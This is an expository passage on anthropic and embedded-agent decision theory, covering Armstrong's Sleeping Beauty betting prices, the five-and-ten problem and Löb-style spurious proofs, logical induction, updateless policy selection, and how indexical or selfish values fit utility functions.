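Nobody in the incubator existed before the coin toss, so nobody could have made a commitment. Armstrong therefore adds a principle of *irrelevant outside details*. If two problems involve identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike, however the problems came about. We can then treat the people in the incubator as copies of an original Beauty and assign them the prices she would have chosen.

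To motivate this principle, Armstrong imagines that Beauty takes another drug, which makes her forget everything before Monday. Someone offers, for a fee, to restore her memories while she decides about the coupon. It seems that she shouldn't pay, since nothing she could remember would affect the decision.

This example supports the principle only up to a point, because a Beauty who has forgotten Sunday still lived through it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to judging a bet by Sunday's probabilities after Sunday has passed, and this objection is stronger in the incubator, where there was no Sunday. Someone who thinks a commitment binds her only because she made it can accept Armstrong's prices for the original experiment but reject them for the incubator.

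### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfish copies have different preferences, so the principle of consistency over time doesn't apply to them. Armstrong works out their prices from a principle of *irrelevant inside details*. If two situations have the same setup, the same possible combinations of linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each combination, and the agents know this, then the agents should make the same decisions in both. We can therefore find a selfish agent's price by matching her utilities to those of an unselfish agent.

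It isn't clear what a selfish agent wants when copies are possible. She has to care about her own near future, or she would have no reason to do anything. In ordinary life, the person with her body tomorrow is also the person with her memories, so it makes no difference whether she identifies her future self by body or by memories.

To separate the two, Armstrong calls the possible people Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. Both exist after tails. After heads, only one exists, and it is equally likely to be either. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a history containing only Snow White has no value for her. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White if both exist, but if only one exists, she cares about that person, even if it is Snow White.

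The table shows what buying at price x is worth from Beauty's point of view.

| | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 1.5x | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
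| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same utilities as the average utilitarian, so by the principle of inside details she also pays 50p. The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is half the total utilitarian's. Halving an agent's utilities doesn't change what she prefers, so she pays 67p.

The halving does matter for someone with mixed motives. An agent who weights the total and the average equally values buying at 1.5 − 2.5x and pays up to 60p. If she replaces the total with physical selfishness, she values buying at 1 − 1.75x and pays up to about 57p.

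In the original experiment, consistency over time is enough to derive the prices for the three unselfish types. In the incubator version, deriving them also requires the principle of outside details. Deriving the two selfish prices requires the principle of inside details in both versions.

Armstrong developed the theory in posts on LessWrong before Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report in 2017. In the comments on *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong, 2011), a reader called Manfred argued that an early version of the inside-details principle was too strong. His example can be constructed by adding a second coin toss. One person exists if the first toss is tails or both tosses are heads, and nobody exists if heads is followed by tails. Anyone who exists still loses x if the first toss is heads or gains 1 − x if it is tails, but an average utilitarian now pays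 67p, because someone is twice as likely to exist after tails as after heads. A principle based only on each person's payoffs could therefore justify either price for a selfish agent.

Armstrong responded by requiring that the two situations have the same setup, meaning the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. This deals with the example, but it makes the principle less neutral than it looks, because much of the disagreement between halfers and thirders is about whether the distribution of people across worlds matters.

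### Caring about outsiders

The average utilitarian's price of 50p assumes that she cares only about herself and her copies. Suppose she also cares about N other people, whom the bet doesn't affect. There are then 1 + N people after heads and 2 + N after tails. She is indifferent about buying when

2(1 − x)/(2 + N) = x/(1 + N), which gives x = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N).

The price is 50p when N is 0, 57p when N is 1 and about 65p when N is 10. It approaches 67p as N grows, so an average utilitarian who cares about a large population bets almost exactly like a total utilitarian.

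This mirrors SSA's difficulty over which observers belong in the reference class. Suppose the class includes N outsiders and Beauty knows she isn't one of them. The probability that someone drawn from the class is a Beauty is 1/(1 + N) after heads and 2/(2 + N) after tails. By Bayes' rule, her credence in tails is therefore 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N), which equals the price the average utilitarian pays.

Halfers who use SSA have to explain why adding strangers to the reference class should affect what Beauty believes about a coin, while average utilitarians have to explain why the existence of strangers should affect what she pays for a coupon. The average utilitarians' question may be slightly easier, because Beauty can at least say whom she cares about, whereas it is unclear what would make one reference class correct.

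In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove more generally that average utilitarianism gives the same verdicts as critical-level utilitarianism if enough people are unaffected by our choices. Critical-level utilitarianism adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds some fixed level. They argue that real populations may be large enough for this result to matter in practice. If so, an average utilitarian who cares about everyone will rarely bet like a halfer.

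### Agents that aren't identical

Beauty's copies are identical, so they can rely on choosing alike. To extend the theory to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents' decisions make it true whenever both believe it.

In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, some linkings are self-confirming and others aren't. If both twins believe they will choose alike, each compares 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection. Both cooperate, so the belief is true. If both believe they will choose differently, each compares 3 for defecting with 0 for cooperating. Both defect, so the belief is false. The causal decision theorist's assumption that the other player will choose as if their decisions were independent is also self-confirming, but both twins then defect and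 get only 1 each.

An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the outside probabilities. Armstrong compares this to a magical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept the brand, but a common ancestor of two agents would want both to have it. He thinks that agents who can commit in advance can get the same result without magic.

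In his example, two non-indexical Beauties each have an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour and so valuing it at 5p more than its face value. They can't assume that they will always make the same decision, but a more limited linking is self-confirming: they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5p. At the lower prices both will buy even if neither likes the colour, and at the higher prices neither will buy even if both like it.

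Between about 67p and 72p, assuming that they will decide alike could lead them to decide differently. At 68p, for example, someone who likes the colour would buy on that assumption and someone who doesn't would refuse. Armstrong concludes that neither buys at any price in this range. Without the assumption, each counts only her own coupon, which is worth at most 55p by the outside probabilities, so both refuse.

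Armstrong doesn't develop the theory for agents who will probably, but not certainly, decide alike. In the coupon example, someone who likes the colour and someone who doesn't may prefer different linkings. It also matters whether they choose a linking before or after learning whether they like the colour.

This is part of a more general bargaining problem. Suppose one linking would give Ann £7 and Bob £3, another would give Ann £3 and Bob £7, and without a linking each would get £1. Both linkings can be self-confirming, and Ann and Bob would each prefer either of them to none. But they disagree about which to adopt, and they can't negotiate from separate rooms. Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing such gains, and he assumes one exists.

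### Would a causal decision theorist agree?

Armstrong expects causal decision theorists to object that the principle of inside details seems to assume evidential decision theory, because it considers only combinations in which the copies choose alike. He answers that all agents, including causal decision theorists, would want others to follow the principle, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits everyone.

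This is unlikely to persuade them. Each twin in the prisoner's dilemma also wants the other to cooperate, but a causal decision theorist doesn't think this gives her a reason to cooperate. And since the people in the incubator didn't exist before the coin toss, they had no chance to make a deal.

Recalculating the prices shows how much depends on the objection. Suppose Beauty still uses the outside probabilities but counts only what her own purchase causes. Her purchase has no effect in the history that contains only Snow White, and after tails she treats Snow White's purchase as fixed.

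- A physically selfish Beauty values buying at 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x, as before, and pays 67p.
- A total utilitarian now gets the same figure, so she also still pays 67p.
- An average utilitarian counts her own gain after tails at half its size, because it is spread over two people. She values buying at 0.25 − 0.5x and still pays 50p.
- A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about Snow White's loss when only Snow White exists, but can't do anything about it. Without that row of the table, her calculation is the same as the physically selfish Beauty's, and her price rises from 50p to 67p.

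So a causal decision theorist can accept three of the four prices, but the principle of inside details fails for her. Under that principle, the psychologically selfish agent and the average utilitarian should decide alike, and they no longer do.

The psychologically selfish Beauty could defend 50p by denying that the two heads histories are different possibilities for her. She would argue that whoever existed after heads would have been her, so she was bound to exist however the coin landed. But this is very close to the halfer's original argument, and it concerns her identity rather than her preferences.

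### Values in place of probabilities

For unselfish agents, Armstrong's theory does avoid anthropic probabilities. The policy formula sets their prices, using a probability of 1/2 for each result and a utility function that specifies how gains to different copies combine. This also explains why the case for thirding in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* is confined to additive games, where the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. A total utilitarian adds gains in the same way, but an average utilitarian doesn't. The paper starts from a more complex game that Shaw devised in 2013. He argues that the halfer chooses correctly in this game and the thirder doesn't, whether they follow CDT or EDT.

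A case in *Against Self-Location* (2024) shows that the way copies value winnings can affect other bets too. Five copies of a person spend a year in induced comas and bet on which number they have been assigned. If they want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, as if each thought she was equally likely to be any of the five. If they instead value winnings in proportion to the recipient's mass, and a copy numbered 10 will be more than twice as heavy as one numbered 1, they should all bet on 10. They then behave as if they were more likely to be the heavier copies, although their evidence has not changed.

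It is less clear that outside probabilities are enough for selfish agents. Armstrong's table assumes that Beauty and Snow White are equally likely to be the one who exists after heads. That is natural for the incubator, but it doesn't fit the original experiment, where Monday's Beauty always wakes up and Tuesday's wakes up only after tails.

Suppose that each day's Beauty is physically selfish and cares only about that day. Always buying benefits Monday's Beauty if the price is below 50p. It benefits Tuesday's Beauty at any price below £1, because she never wakes up after heads and so never loses. But neither knows which day it is, so they have to follow the same rule. If we give their interests equal weight, the price is again 67p. The outside probabilities don't determine these weights, though a credence about which day it is would have.

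The theory therefore moves much of the dispute into the agent's utilities, where halfers and thirders no longer need to be disagreeing about a fact. One may care about whoever exists in her place and the other may not, and neither has to be mistaken. Armstrong thinks that such preferences should determine what we mean by personal identity, rather than the other way round. (Whether an agent would want to keep selfish preferences is a separate question.)

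*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to choosing beliefs based on whether one is altruistic or selfish. The objection doesn't directly apply to ADT, because Armstrong doesn't say that an altruist and an egoist should have different credences in tails. But this also means that ADT has no answer for a Beauty who isn't betting and only wants to know how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

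Armstrong replies that probability is the wrong tool for such questions. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, limit how an agent may update but allow different priors. Our intuitions may not help either, since they evolved in creatures that were never duplicated. These are good reasons to distrust confident answers, but they don't prove there is no correct credence.

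SIA fails if the expected number of observers is infinite. Armstrong says that ADT still works in that case if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. Bounded utilities do seem to be enough, but having finitely many options doesn't help a total utilitarian if there are infinitely many copies after both heads and tails. Buying the coupon then means an infinite loss on heads and an infinite gain on tails, so she can't calculate an expected value even though she has only two options.

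## Reasoning about the whole history from inside it

To use the policy formula, an agent needs the probability of every history under every policy it might have. Each problem so far has supplied these probabilities. The driver knew the highway, and Dorothea knew exactly how Theodora's choices depended on her own. An agent in an ordinary world has to work out the probabilities itself, although it is part of the history it is reasoning about.

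Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty by comparing two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. The result is a function of the buttons he presses. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, meaning she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on. She is smaller than that world and can't store a full model of it, since the model would have to include her and therefore the model itself. Her choice is also a fact about that world. She will take only one of her options, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks how the others would have turned out.

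Someone who studies Emmy from outside can replace her with a different agent and see which does better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. Emmy can't observe where the division lies.

### Five dollars or ten

The *five-and-ten problem* shows that an agent can fail even when it knows everything about a very simple world. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

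Conditional probabilities are undefined for an act that the agent is sure it won't do, so Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that uses proofs instead. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount and taking $10 leads to a smaller amount. It takes $5 if it finds such a proof and $10 otherwise. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail.

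To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent has time to find. It then takes $5.
2. The universe pays out what the agent takes, so the agent gets $5 and the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
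4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove this conditional.
5. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, the agent finds it, and it takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although it contains no mistake. The agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 leaves it with nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a long search is how the agent finds the proof.

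People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent makes an equally odd prediction about the better option, and so never takes it. The agent lacks a sound logical counterfactual, a way to suppose that its program returns something it doesn't return.

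### Repairs and their costs

The agent above takes $10 only by default. We could instead let it search for any proof of what both acts pay, shortest proofs first, and then take the better act. It now takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. But this works only because the universe is simple. If we replace the universe with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

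Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain its hardware will run its program correctly, so every act has a nonzero probability. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but they can still mislead the agent, as in the earlier cosmic-ray example. Spurious proofs also remain possible, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

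An agent can get better evidence through *epsilon-exploration*, which means sometimes trying the acts it doesn't favour. It mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about other occasions. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. After enough similar problems, it learns that $10 bills are worth $10.

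Exploration requires the agent to make some bad choices, and it works only if similar problems keep coming up. The agent can also learn the wrong thing from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her program. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare experiment, so when the guard does steal as an experiment, she finds that stealing benefits her. But she wouldn't get the job if she stole as a matter of policy. An agent whom others predict needs to know the consequences of acting predictably, which she can't learn from unpredictable experiments.

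### How much mathematics to ignore

An agent could know the laws of its universe, the starting conditions and its own program, and still not know what they imply. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes is called *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory rules it out by giving every logical truth a probability of 1, so a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own program already knows what it will do.

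An agent needs more than rough starting probabilities for mathematical statements and a rule for updating them on each theorem it proves. By a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that a rich enough mathematical theory implies. The truth is therefore missing from the agent's hypotheses, and its beliefs may keep swinging back and forth.

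*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, avoids this by asking for less. A program sets prices for mathematical statements, and each price serves as a probability. Simple trading programs look for profitable bets, and the prices adjust so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Someone who has calculated further can still win money from the program, but quick calculations won't keep beating it. (The traders might also help with counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, outlines a scheme in which each agent in a series learns how to get what it wants from what earlier agents did and what the traders predicted.)

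An ordinary card game helps show how logical uncertainty creates a new problem for updateless choice. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then gives his honest probability p that her card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her only 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

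She can plan this because she knows before the deal which cards she might get. An embedded agent will think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered and so couldn't have planned for. Demski and Garrabrant see this as a serious limit on updateless decision theory.

The same difficulty arises for facts that an agent could in principle have worked out. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before the agent calculates the digit, paying is the better policy, just as it was before the coin toss. But once she finds that the digit is odd, the history with an even digit contradicts arithmetic, which the history with the other coin result did not.

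To pay anyway, she has to choose her policy as if she hadn't done the calculation. If Omega uses the trillionth digit of π, she only has to ignore an obscure fact. But if Omega uses the first digit after the decimal point, she has to plan as if π might begin 3.2, and a planner who knows that little mathematics can't be trusted with other decisions.

### An early plan for later thoughts

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed a compromise. An agent that has time to run a logical inductor for n steps first runs it for a much smaller number, f(n). It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that turns its later beliefs into an act. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, an agent with a million steps available chooses its policy after about 20. It still uses what it learns afterwards, but only as that policy specifies. The agent also explores occasionally.

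Demski considers what such an agent does in the long run, as n grows:

- In the five-and-ten problem, it learns from exploring and takes the $10.
- It pays Omega if the digit of π is too hard to work out in the first f(n) steps.
- In a version of Newcomb's problem, it can calculate for longer than the predictor and so work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that waited to do this would take both boxes, and the predictor would expect that. Demski's agent settles on one-boxing early, by a calculation short enough for the predictor to reproduce.
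- It refuses to pay the honest researcher who writes about the scandal, since a policy of paying doesn't make the scandal less likely.

(If the predictor fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent one-boxes slightly more than 95% of the time. This earns it almost $50 more on average than always one-boxing.)

In another case, an agent's choice depends on whether it ignores evidence that it exists. A creator runs the agent only if it predicts that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it chooses its policy before its beliefs imply that it exists. But it seems quite reasonable to give an agent its sensory data from the start. The agent could then infer that it exists, and it would have no reason to plant the flowers.

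Demski thinks the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent can prove early on that crossing leads to 0. It will then choose a policy of staying, so it will cross only to explore, and crossing will get it 0. The statement that crossing leads to 0 is therefore true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. The agent stops crossing except to explore, and each time it does, it gets 0, as it expected. Choosing a smaller f(n) only delays this. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

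The larger problem is how to choose f. If f grows too quickly, the agent learns facts it would have done better to ignore. If it grows too slowly, the agent chooses its policy using nearly worthless beliefs. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f.

Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but make the first decision depend on even cruder beliefs. He thinks the problem has no general solution because, unless an agent happens to start with the right prior, it can't know which facts to ignore without having thought about them. Demski would rather rely on human intuitions about what to ignore. He worries that an agent that ignores too much could give control to beings we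 don't think exist.

### Committing too early

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto accepts that an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by a given prior should be updateless. He objects that this can be a poor aim when the prior is poor, and illustrates the objection with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. Going straight then has the higher expected value if the driver is more than 90% confident that the other will swerve.

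Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken starts out 95% confident that her opponent will swerve. She could think further about him, but if she discovers that he is going straight, she will want to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this can exploit it. Given her initial beliefs, it may look better to stop thinking and commit to going straight. If her opponent is equally confident that she will swerve, he does the same and they crash. Such agents are in a *commitment race*, in which each tries to commit before learning too much about the other.

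She can't escape this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If the way she decides depends on what she has learned, her opponent can exploit that too, and if it doesn't, she is ignoring the facts after all. She can still do better than crash. For example, when an opponent refuses to swerve, she could plan to go straight often enough that he regrets refusing. But this is another commitment, and whether it is wise depends on how likely she thinks such opponents are to respond to it.

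Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they hold on to mistaken priors and fail to coordinate. This is a judgement rather than a result, and he acknowledges that others may exploit agents who always update and take much of what they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to coordinate easily. Soto disagrees, because their opponents would be equally sophisticated, so they might find it no easier to predict one another than we do.

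### Learning to be updateless

Finding the best policy can be too much work even if the agent knows which prior to use. The umbrella problem had three possible forecasts and eight policies. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals before choosing between two acts might see any of 1,024 sequences, so it has 2^1,024 policies. Demski and Garrabrant find it strange that, under updateless decision theory, the earlier self does this search, even though it knows less and may be less capable.

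A variant called UDT1.01 distinguishes between signals an agent receives from the world and the results of its own thinking. The agent can list the possible signals in advance and plan a response to each, but it can't do this for the results of its thinking. To choose a good plan, it has to estimate how each part would affect its expected utility, and it reacts to these estimates without a planned response. If it also planned responses to the estimates, the plan would become far larger and need further estimates.

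UDT1.01 therefore leaves some decisions until the agent faces them. When the agent reaches a situation, it uses its current estimates to shift probability towards whichever act most improves expected utility across all the histories in its plan, including those its observations have ruled out. It could pay Omega without having planned to, if it estimates that its willingness to pay affects what happens when the coin lands the other way.

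A theorem supports this method. Suppose an agent has any way of responding to its situations, and a small part of its response to one of them is replaced with what some method recommends. Under the theorem's assumptions, no method does better as the replacement than UDT1.01. But the assumptions are strong, and one can't simply use a logical inductor to supply the estimates. The method also doesn't correct bad estimates, such as ones implying that taking the $10 leads to nothing. Soto adds that work of this kind assumes there aren't too many facts that the agent would be harmed by learning.

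### Predicting a universe that includes oneself

The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by reasoning about what its own program would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is uncertain which program it is. Each of its hypotheses, called a *universe*, assigns probabilities to everything the agent will observe and do. The agent updates these hypotheses on its observations and its own acts. It evaluates an act by conditioning on doing that act.

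Suppose the agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with another agent much like itself, with the same payoffs as before. It gives a weight of 0.45 to universes where both cooperate, 0.45 to those where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. Whichever act it conditions on, the other player does the same with probability 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. Cooperating is the better choice above 0.75, so the agent cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world would give the other player a 0.5 probability of cooperating either way. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

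The choice therefore depends on whether the prior links the agent's behaviour to that of others. Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, and they prove that such a prior always contains such links. A description of two players is shorter if they run the same program than if they run different ones.

Their main convergence theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's prior assigns positive weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They also prove that when such agents play a game repeatedly, the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, twins can cooperate in such an equilibrium but not in a Nash equilibrium.

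A grain of truth is hard to secure because the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. Adding its current behaviour to the hypotheses changes the prior, which may change the behaviour again. Meulemans and colleagues get round this problem with an idealised predictor that can answer questions about programs that use it. An earlier such device, the reflective oracle, avoids paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

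Meulemans and colleagues prove that their predictor exists, but all the agents in a universe must share it, and no computer could run those agents. The researchers expect any practical version to lack a grain of truth. So the framework shows how an agent's choice can be one of the facts it predicts, but not how an agent smaller than its world could make the predictions.

### Does this avoid logical counterfactuals?

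Meulemans and colleagues say that their agent gets the benefits of functional decision theory without logical counterfactuals. The agent never has to suppose that a known program returns something other than its actual output. It only works out which universes remain likely given an action. To keep the conditional probabilities defined, they assume a *grain of uncertainty*, under which every finite history has a positive probability. A single hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough for this.

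This avoids reasoning from a contradiction, but it doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about acts the agent never takes. Suppose an agent facing the two bills gives a weight of 99% to universes where it takes $5 and gets $5, 0.9% to universes where it takes $10 and gets nothing, and 0.1% to universes where it takes $10 and gets $10. Conditional on taking $10, it expects $1, so it takes the $5 and gets what it predicted. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it concerns the history that actually unfolds, and the agent's predictions about that history were already right.

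Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make that policy the agent's best response. They add that embedded agents may be especially prone to being trapped by such beliefs, since they can treat any departure from their usual behaviour as evidence that they live in a bad universe. They suggest more active exploration as a remedy, though random acts can also do the agent lasting damage.

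What the agent concludes would happen if its program returned something else therefore depends on its prior. A prior that favors simplicity may help, because a universe that pays out whatever the agent takes is easier to describe than one that makes an exception for $10 bills. But how simple a description is depends on the language it uses, and the agent may not start with a suitable one.

The framework also does only part of what functional decision theory was meant to do. Meulemans and colleagues chose the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, partly because they found functional decision theory hard to formalise in their setting. An agent whose prior links drinking tea to a harmful gene may give up tea, because it has no separate way to distinguish a correlation due to a gene from one due to a twin. The agent also updates on everything it sees, so once it knows that Omega's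 digit is odd, it keeps its $100.

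## Keeping one's own values under an outside view

Even an agent that could work out the probability of every history would need a utility U(h) for each history h. U(h) depends only on what happens in h. A history contains people and dates, but nothing in it marks one person as "me" or one date as "now". Many ordinary wishes rely on these words. Someone with a headache wants *her* headache to stop, and soon. *Indexical values* like these refer to the agent by its place in a history.

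We can write an indexical value as a function V(h, i), where h is a history and i is a location in it, meaning a particular person at a particular time. Armstrong's two nationalists have the same V, since each wants "my country" to win. Armstrong observes that they are no longer identical if each replaces the pronoun with a country's name. One then wants France to win, say, and the other Germany, so each has a utility function over histories, but the two functions differ. A selfish agent who wants to use the policy formula has to replace "me" in a similar way.

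### A gift between copies

Suppose a machine will copy Ann tonight. A will wake up in Ann's old body and B in a new one. Both will have all her memories, and each will see a label with her letter on it. A can then give up 1 unit of welfare so that B gains 3, while B has nothing to decide.

If Ann thinks of herself as equally likely to become either, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = +1 to her, so she hopes A will pay. A wakes up, reads her label and sees that paying would cost her 1. If A is selfish, she refuses, even though Ann knew that A would read this label.

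Unless there is some further fact about whether Ann will be A or B, the two halves in this sum can only measure how much she cares about each. The 0.3 in the umbrella problem was a probability because it rains in some histories and not in others, but here Ann knows the whole history, and both A and B are in it. So "equally likely to become either" is already one of the possible ways to replace "me".

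| What replaces "me" | Value of paying | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Ann" | Depends on who counts as Ann | Unclear |
| Ann's original body | −1 | Refuse |
| Whoever continues Ann's memories, averaged | +1 | Pay |
| Whoever continues Ann's memories, added up | +2 | Pay |
| Everyone who runs Ann's decision procedure, added up | +2 | Pay |

A name identifies someone only while exactly one person has it. Even then, people can know the name without knowing that it is theirs, which they need to know in order to act. Lewis's god on the tallest mountain could want the god on the tallest mountain to be safe and still not know that he was the one who should take cover.

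If Ann's utility function gives weight only to her original body, she and A never disagree. But B inherits the same function, so she will devote her life to A. For B to care about herself, the function would have to refer to "this body", which is indexical again. A reader of one of Wei Dai's posts compared such a reference to a number that gives a position in a computer's memory. The number still leads to the right data if you move the whole computer, but not if you copy the number to a different computer.

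If memory is what counts, A and B both matter, and A has to treat B's gain as her own even years later, when they may have little in common. Memories also fade. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, a general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. This is a problem for anyone who thinks memory makes all three the same person. It is less of a problem for a utility function, because the boy can care about the general without the general caring about the boy, but someone still has to choose how much weight each gives to the others.

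Counting everyone who runs the same decision procedure as Ann fits updateless theory best. But it includes strangers, such as a duplicate of Ann on a distant planet whom she will never meet. It may also exclude Ann's own future self, who will run a different procedure if Ann learns a better way to make decisions. MacAskill's doubts about what counts as running the same procedure would then also apply to whom Ann cares about.

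### Replacing "now" with a date

Values that refer to "now" cause similar trouble. Suppose Ann values a reward of x dollars that is t days away at x/(1 + t). Today she prefers $110 in 31 days, which is worth 3.44 to her, to $100 in 30 days, which is worth 3.23. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100 to her, while the $110 is still a day away and worth only 55, so she takes the $100.

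If she replaces "now" with today's date and never changes it, she will wait for the $110, but she will also lose her impatience. On day 30, she will give that day and the next weights of 1/31 and 1/32, which are almost equal, and in old age she will hardly mind any short delay. An agent who discounts at a constant rate doesn't have this problem. If each day counts 1% less than the one before, the ratio between the weights of day 30 and day 31 is the same whichever day she judges it from.

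### Does selfishness last?

Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. Tonight, for example, Ann would rather A paid, so if she can edit her own values, she will make both copies care equally about each other.

This depends on where she starts. If Ann cares only about her original body, she wants A to refuse and has no reason to change anything. A selfish A who has read her label has no reason to change either, because caring about B would only make her lose 1. Armstrong's claim is therefore plausible for agents who care about several successors and expect to be copied. Even they might prefer to leave each copy free to be selfish, as parents may want their children to live their own lives, but Ann would give up welfare by acting on that preference.

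Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asked how one could design a selfish agent at all. He described three ways:

- Its utility depends only on what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
- Its utility depends on the whole world but includes a detailed description of one individual, fixed when the agent is created.
- It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

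Dai thinks that human selfishness can't have begun with a detailed description, because nobody is born with one in their brain. With either of the other two designs, an agent's earlier and later selves disagree, and the agent would not pay Omega. A reply to the post describes a case much like Ann's, in which one copy can have 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2. Before the copying, an agent that cares about its own perceptions wants its future self to give the 2 units, but that future self takes the 1.

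If an agent starts out caring about everyone, it matters when she fixes her values. A and B share every observation until they wake up, so Ann cares about both. Once A reads her label, she stops caring about B. If Ann fixes her values this evening, A will pay, but if A fixes them after reading the label, she won't. Dai adds that a human might instead decide that it was a mistake to let her observations change her values, and rewind them. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational.

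One reader wondered whether people have selfish values at all, or only assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The difference matters because an agent who corrected all her factual mistakes would lose that assumption but could keep selfish values.

By 2023, Dai was unsure whether his own theory was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed the problems UDT had revealed. The first is that indexical values are not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent who has them may want to replace them when it considers its future choices. UDT avoids this problem only because its utility function cannot express such values, yet humans seem to have them. Dai also asked where people's preferences about self-location come from, if rival views on it are really different preferences.

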